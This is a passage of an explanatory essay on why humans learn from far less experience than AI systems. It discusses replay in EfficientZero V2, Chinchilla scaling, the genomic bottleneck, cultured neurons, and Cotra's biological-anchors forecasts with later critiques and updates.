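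V2's published settings allow a rough count of its internal practice. For every real move, V2 trains on 256 stored positions. If it runs one new search of 16 simulations on each, that adds about 4,100 imagined moves. Over the full training on one game, that comes to 26 million replayed positions and 410 million imagined moves, or about 436 million in total. DQN made 50 million real moves and replayed each about eight times, for a total of 450 million. V2's total is a low estimate, because each stored position may require several searches. So V2 scored slightly better than DQN with about as much practice, but nearly all of V2's practice was replayed or imagined.

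The usual reply is that brains practise internally too. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experience during rest and sleep. People dream about Tetris after playing it for hours, and sometimes a solution comes to them after they have stopped thinking about a problem. Nobody knows how many games a person plays this way, because much of the practice may be unconscious. Byrnes doubts that it is, arguing that the hippocampus broadcasts a memory so widely that the person would notice. Byrnes adds that someone absorbed in a memory is not attending to the outside world, so replay would replace new experience instead of adding to it.

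Even if Byrnes is wrong about consciousness, replay of the kind neuroscientists have recorded seems too slow to close the gap. In rats, it often runs ten or twenty times faster than the original events. A brain that replayed without pause at twenty times normal speed would replay 20 moves for each real one, compared with V2's 4,100. The brain could make up for this if its imagined steps were larger. A Frostbite player can think "finish the igloo, then go in" as two steps, whereas V2 has to imagine every movement of the joystick. But planning in such large steps would itself be an advantage of the brain's algorithm over V2's.

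The right count depends on the purpose. For a company training robots, real experience is expensive and imagined experience is cheap, so only the two hours of real play matter, as Byrnes accepts. For anyone trying to infer how the brain learns, the imagined experience matters too. V2 shows that known methods can replace real play with computation, but it doesn't show that they learn as much as a brain does from each step of practice.

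### How much data a larger network saves

Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain is very large. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it has 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), compared with roughly 5 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) in a leading language model. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is uncertain, the brain is 20 times as large.

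DeepMind researchers measured how size and data trade off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

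Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. A developer with a fixed amount of it should choose the point where making the network 1% larger would help exactly as much as adding 1% more data. This happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β, which makes the size term, *A*/*N*^α, equal to β/α times the data term, *B*/*D*^β. Now suppose that the network becomes infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1 + β/α times its old value before the loss gets any worse. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

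(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

which is about 8.5 with the Chinchilla exponents. A network only 20 times as large would need about 4.5 times less data.

Patel estimates that leading models train on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood, and that an infinitely large network would still need almost 6,000 times as much. Patel therefore claims that size cannot explain the gap.

The limit of 8.5 depends on where the calculation starts. Companies often train small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and for a model like that the formula gives a possible saving of about 55-fold. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained different constants, which give about 7-fold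 from the recommended starting point and 170-fold for the small Llama. Patel's conclusion still holds, since all of these are far below 6,000, but size could explain more of the gap for small models than "about ten times" suggests.

The formula also implies that more data cannot fully make up for a small network, because the loss cannot fall below *E* + *A*/*N*^α. This may matter for self-driving cars. A car computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, about 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. If driving follows a law of the same form, some of the billions of miles of data are compensating for a small network, and beyond a certain point more data stops helping.

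The Chinchilla fit is based on models that mostly saw each piece of text once, whereas later work found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. The largest models had about 16 billion parameters, so applying the fit to an infinitely large network is an extreme extrapolation. All the models were the same kind of network, trained in the same way on text that someone else had collected. A learner that chooses what to look at, or has a better prior, might follow a different curve. Patel concludes that people do follow a different curve, which seems right, but the formula cannot show whether the difference comes from their learning algorithm, their prior or the kind of data they get.

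In Atari games, larger networks have not helped so reliably. When Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's network about five times as large without other changes, its average score over the middle half of results fell from 0.84 to 0.72, probably because it overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental details of its limited data. Averaging the estimates of five separate networks, together about as large as the enlarged one, raised the score to 0.96. This took about 8 times as much computation as the original, compared with 14 times for the single large network. EfficientZero's designers cut MuZero's prediction network from 16 blocks of layers to one and found that the smaller network was good enough. A large brain may therefore help only when combined with a way of learning that prevents overfitting.

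### What fits in a genome

Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some people regard this as the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel objects that the genome is too small for that. It has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes (Patel says 3, which would be one byte per base pair), and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up several terabytes. The genome has less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, so it cannot contain a trained network's weights.

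The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts the arithmetic but concludes that much of what animals can do comes from wiring they did not have to learn. *A critique of pure learning* (2019) points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. The genome of the tiny worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list each of its roughly 7,000 neural connections. The human genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain, so it has to use rules, such as which types of cell connect to which and at what distance. A short rule can specify billions of connections. Zador calls the genome's limited size the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may help, because the genome has room only for wiring patterns that are useful in many situations.

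Experiments with artificial networks give this idea some support. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues (2024) compressed the weights of several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Without further training, the networks they rebuilt from the compressed description performed almost as well as the fully trained ones. These networks were small and did tasks such as recognising images, so the result shows that compression can preserve innate ability, but not how much innate ability the human genome encodes.

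We can also infer little from the size of the genome about how much time a good prior can save. In the Occam bound from the previous section, the strong prior had a 500-fold advantage over the weak one, and the difference between them was about 7,200 bits. That is 900 bytes, or roughly a millionth of the genome. A few general expectations, such as that objects last and that similar things behave alike, might easily fit in that space. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for Frostbite, but it could make people fast learners without storing as many weights as a language model has.

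The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's main discovery was a set of reward functions, or more generally loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to get better at. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval would direct a general learning system to the parts of experience that matter. Such rules take up little space in the genome. Patel partly agrees. He thinks evolution probably found good loss functions and settings for learning, while each person learns the equivalent of a neural network's weights.

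Curiosity is the best-tested example. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020), which earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the full Atari benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may play for hours without earning a point. But Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames for the hardest games, and Dubey and colleagues' curious agent was also far slower than people. So the right rewards can make a task learnable but still slow to learn. Byrnes, who has written a lot about the brain's reward system, likewise attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered form of model-based learning.

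Evolution is an incomplete explanation unless we specify what it supplied. If it supplied wiring that favours certain hypotheses, that wiring is a form of prior knowledge. If it supplied a better way of learning from experience, then crediting evolution is the same as crediting the brain's algorithm.

### Children's sensory data

Childhood experience, rather than evolution, might explain why humans learn faster. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data through the eyes, over 50 times the text used to train a large language model. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second, and the two eyes see much of the same thing. With those corrections, a twelve-year-old has received about 300 terabytes. The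 largest open training sets contain around 40 trillion tokens, or about 20 terabytes of information once the predictable part of the text is removed. The child would still have received 15 times as much.

Patel counts sensory data in tokens instead and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, hundreds of times fewer than a leading model is trained on. The two estimates disagree because nobody knows how many bits of vision are equivalent to one token of text. Vision is also highly repetitive from one moment to the next, so there is less to learn than the number of bits suggests.

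Patel's example of blind people is a better test than either calculation. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. Without it, a child's lead of 15 to 1 becomes a deficit of about 1 to 7, yet blind children are no less intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less language than hearing people. This example is less convincing, because a deaf child among fluent signers can get a full supply of language. Deaf children who get little language early on, whether signed or spoken, often have lasting difficulties with it. The quantity of sensory data therefore explains little, but some kinds of experience are hard to replace. Blind children can still learn about solid objects by touch, choose what to explore and find out what their actions do.

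### Neurons that learned Pong

Cultured neurons lack childhood experience and the organisation of a brain, so they might show whether living cells learn efficiently without either. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong. Electrical pulses encoded the ball's position, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The culture received a predictable pulse after a hit and random stimulation after a miss. Within five minutes, the cultures began to hit the ball more often.

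*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2024) then compared such cultures with DQN, PPO and another standard agent. With equal playing time, the cultures improved faster than all three. But none of these agents was designed to learn from little data, and a few minutes is too short for them to learn much. V2 plays the Atari version of Pong almost perfectly after two hours, while the cultures got only modestly better and never played well. The experimenters also chose how to present the ball and how to turn the cells' activity into movement, which may have made the task easier. It is also unclear whether whole brains learn games by the same process. The experiment suggests that living neurons can adapt quickly to simple feedback, but it does not explain how a person learns Frostbite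 in ten minutes.

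## What forecasters of AI have drawn from the gap

Anyone who forecasts AI from the example of the brain has to decide how much experience a machine will need. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need a few decades of experience, while one that learned like the networks of 2020 might need millions of times more, and the cost of training would rise in proportion. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made numerical estimates for both cases in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

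### From brains to training costs

Cotra estimated how many FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer, it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her simplest estimate uses the lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to adulthood. She assumed that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a person needs about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program of 2019.

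Her neural network anchors start from the amount of data that artificial networks need:

Train FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes the model to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *KP*^α is the number of stretches of that length that training requires. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α are constants that describe how the amount of data needed grows with the size of the model. With α = 0.8, the value Cotra used in a worked example, a model ten times as large needs about six times as many stretches.

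She assumed a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon, *H*. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while someone who runs a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. She therefore used three ranges for *H* and added anchors based on the genome and on evolution.

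| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
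| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the estimates are too low.)

Cotra then projected computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when a developer could afford such a training run. According to a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, the median date was 2052, with about an 8% chance before 2030.

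The lowest of the network medians, 10³¹ FLOP, covers 10¹⁵ seconds of experience at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 32 million years. A person needs 10⁹ seconds, so even this median includes a million-fold difference in data use. It is seven orders of magnitude above the raw lifetime figure, of which the larger model accounts for one and the extra experience for six. A million is a low estimate of the difference, since putting Cotra's central values into the formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, which would make it 20 million-fold. Epoch AI likewise puts the short-horizon median at about 10³² FLOP.

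### Learning to learn

Despite these numbers, Cotra thought a transformative model, once trained, would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, not a million times more slowly, because it would either take over a wide range of jobs or do research in areas its training had not covered. But she doubted that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts a network by the same simple rule after every batch of examples, and decades of use had not made it dramatically more data-efficient. She instead expected developers to use gradient descent for meta-learning, which means training a network until it becomes a fast learner itself.

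The training run would then stand in for evolution as well as childhood. Cotra's best guess was that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection had tuned the brain's architecture, motivation and rules for changing its connections, partly for the ability to learn. An animal's success at learning shows up over its lifetime, so she took generation lengths of months or years as a default for *H*. This is the reasoning behind the long-horizon anchor.

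Cotra also estimated the cost of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She allowed one hour of play per data point and a network of 3 billion parameters running at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. With *K* = 1,700, the formula gives

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(Her written-out sum has 10¹¹ where the parameter count should be, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her result.) That would have cost $200 million at her 2020 prices, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it. The language models that later matched people's speed at winning levels for the first time, in Botos and colleagues' games, had learned mostly by predicting text and practising reasoning. This suggests that some ability to learn quickly can come from training with much shorter horizons, which Cotra had listed as one reason her long-horizon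 estimates might be too high.

The evolution anchor assumes that training would take as much computation as natural selection did. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), for 10¹⁶ seconds. She thought developers could probably do better, because population sizes in nature were not set to save computation and survival is a noisy test of ability. On these figures, AlphaStar's whole training run took less computation than one second of evolution, yet it produced a player far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

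### Why the lifetime anchor got 5%

Cotra first raised the lifetime estimate about a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. Her main reason was that existing models had used far more than a lifetime of data. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, about 100 lifetimes at human reading speed. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had used 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar 10,000. The AlphaStar figure may be much too high, because a later reconstruction from its published training settings gives 13,300 years of self-play, or about 400 lifetimes.

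She also argued that any inefficiency in a model's design counts twice, because a larger network needs more computation each second and more seconds of training. Comparing technology with nature supported the same view. Man-made devices tend to need 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture, and a lifetime of learning seemed to her more like manufacture. Evolution adds only modestly to the gap, in that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language or objects that researchers would have to build in or let the model learn.

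Cotra then lowered her probability that training a transformative model would take only as much compute as companies could already afford. She reasoned that if such a model cost little more than AlphaStar, someone would have trained one, or at least something with a massive economic effect. She set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions toward the upper end. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, compared with 10% of the short-horizon one, and moved the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

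Even after these changes, Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could be right in only two ways. A model much smaller than the brain might be enough, but that would require better designs than evolution found. Or a brain-sized model might need vastly less data than the trend in machine learning implied, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that within a few years. So the gap in data use was one of her main reasons for giving the anchor a low weight.

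### Objections to the low weight

Byrnes replied in 2021 by considering what would follow if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, if people could understand it, and if researchers will eventually work it out. In that case, the data needs of current networks are weak evidence about the new algorithm. The market argument also fails, because no company can use a method that nobody has discovered. Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning at least 25% likely, that transformative AI would follow within ten years of the discovery and cost under $10 million to train.

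Byrnes also objected that the thousandfold adjustment for human engineering would count the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already translates the brain's activity into computer operations, and performing them would take about 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. The true factor might even be below 1. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer can replace such a circuit with a single sine function.

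This limits Cotra's estimate more than it refutes it. Her anchors describe what training would require with 2020 algorithms, and she treated breakthroughs separately, as part of algorithmic progress. Byrnes said explicitly that the argument gave no evidence for its assumptions, and a commenter replied that the argument depends almost entirely on them. The weight the lifetime anchor deserves then depends on how likely the discovery is, which cannot be determined from the speed of human learning alone.

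Another objection came from the progress of language models. In a 2022 discussion, one forecaster argued that Cotra's update had rested on machine learning being very sample-inefficient and on nobody having succeeded yet. By then, models such as Google's PaLM could often pick up a task from a few examples in their input, so perhaps only a better training method was missing. Others answered that bees can also learn from a few examples, and that improvement on short tasks is expected under both the lifetime anchor and the network anchors. The lifetime anchor would gain support if skill on short tasks extended to long ones with little extra training. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but developers trained them intensively for this, so the improvement is weaker evidence for the lifetime anchor than it looks.

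A neuroscientist who studies brain development argued that it makes little sense to estimate evolution and lifetime learning separately. Before a mouse opens its eyes, its retina produces waves of activity that travel to the visual cortex. These waves may act as evolved synthetic training data. A newborn brain would then resemble a pretrained network, and an estimate of lifetime learning would leave out most of the training. Byrnes answered that retinal waves carry too little information to do this and probably save a few days of development at most. He argued that evolution's real contribution was the learning algorithm, the architecture and the reward function.

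As with the genome, counting bits does not show how much data a prior can save. But the objection holds even if the waves do very little. Developers have to design, copy or search for whatever evolution supplied. The lifetime anchor is about right if they can write it down in a few pages of code, but if they have to search for it, the compute required moves towards the long-horizon or evolution figures.

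### One premise, opposite forecasts

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes put a 75% chance on the claim that a single gaming PC could run artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed, after a few years of work on making the AGI more efficient. AGI here means a system that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. Byrnes estimated that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would be more than enough to run it, and in 2025 guessed that about one consumer graphics card would be enough to train it too.

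The claim about training is harder to defend. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10⁹ seconds of experience takes 10²³ FLOP, so a card that sustained that rate would need 32 years. Byrnes expects to save a factor of perhaps 100 by implementing the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its neurons, which would cut the time to about four months, but gives no justification for that factor. The estimate also assumes that the algorithm would learn from as little data as humans do. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, and has no good explanation for the difference.

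Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, also thinks that current AI lacks something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes has pointed out that the two views are compatible. Byrnes is estimating how much computation AGI will need once someone finds the missing idea, and Bouchard is estimating how long the search will take, which could be decades even if the idea needs little computation.

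The LessWrong essay rejects both conclusions. The author attributes most of the gap to prior knowledge, brain size and unequal comparisons, and expects familiar methods such as learned world models and replay to close most of the rest. These methods mostly save data by using more computation, so the author thinks training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can provide. The author also gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That prediction is unusually testable. However, a survey of known methods can't rule out an unknown one that needs less data and less computation.

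The disagreement has practical consequences. Governments could monitor AGI projects that need large data centres, but probably not ones that run on gaming PCs.

Patel treats the size of the gap and its effect on timelines as separate questions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that inefficient learners can still be hugely valuable because developers can spread the cost of training over so many uses. Patel expected this to work best for common tasks and less well in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. For those jobs, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

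Five months later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, was much more optimistic about that plan. Earlier in the year Patel had thought superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, but now forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, had changed Patel's mind about AI research. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The shorter timeline therefore depends on AI being able to do the research that closes the gap, or to make progress without closing it.

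Skill at games need not imply that full automation is near, either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam in 2027, but still gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

### How the anchors compare with events

By 2026, most forecasts of AGI were much earlier than Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. In Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, it grows about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Computation alone grew 3.6-fold, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year instead of the projected 1.3 times. Cotra had based her estimate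 of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. With the observed growth rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

Faster growth in effective compute also reduces the number of years the data gap adds to a forecast. A million-fold increase takes about eleven years at 3.6-fold annual growth but only about six at 10.7-fold. The choice between assuming a lifetime's data and a million times as much therefore affects the forecast date less than it seemed to in 2020, if that growth continues.

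Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and is still not AGI. This argument treats the horizon as the length of task a model can perform, but in Cotra's formula it is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training. A model trained with short horizons might still manage long tasks, so success on short tasks does not rule out the anchor.

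The growth of effective compute allows a more direct check. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year for the next six years, a leading training run in 2026 would be equivalent to one using about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime median and about 1/70 of the short-horizon median.

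The raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP has been a poor forecast for deep learning. PaLM passed it in 2022, but world economic growth has not risen tenfold, the increase that Cotra's definition of transformation requires. The adjusted version has lost some credibility, but not all. Training runs have passed its median, but about half of its probability lies above that point, and the newest models may not have had their full economic effect. The network anchors remain largely untested because, on this estimate, training runs have not reached even the lowest of their medians. Byrnes's version is also untested because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has found.

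Effective compute is also a poor measure of whether machines now learn from less experience, because an algorithm can reduce computation without reducing the data needed. Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. A leading model may now train on 100 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 33,000 lifetimes to read. That is a thirtieth of the experience in Cotra's lowest network median, but over 300 times what GPT-3 used.
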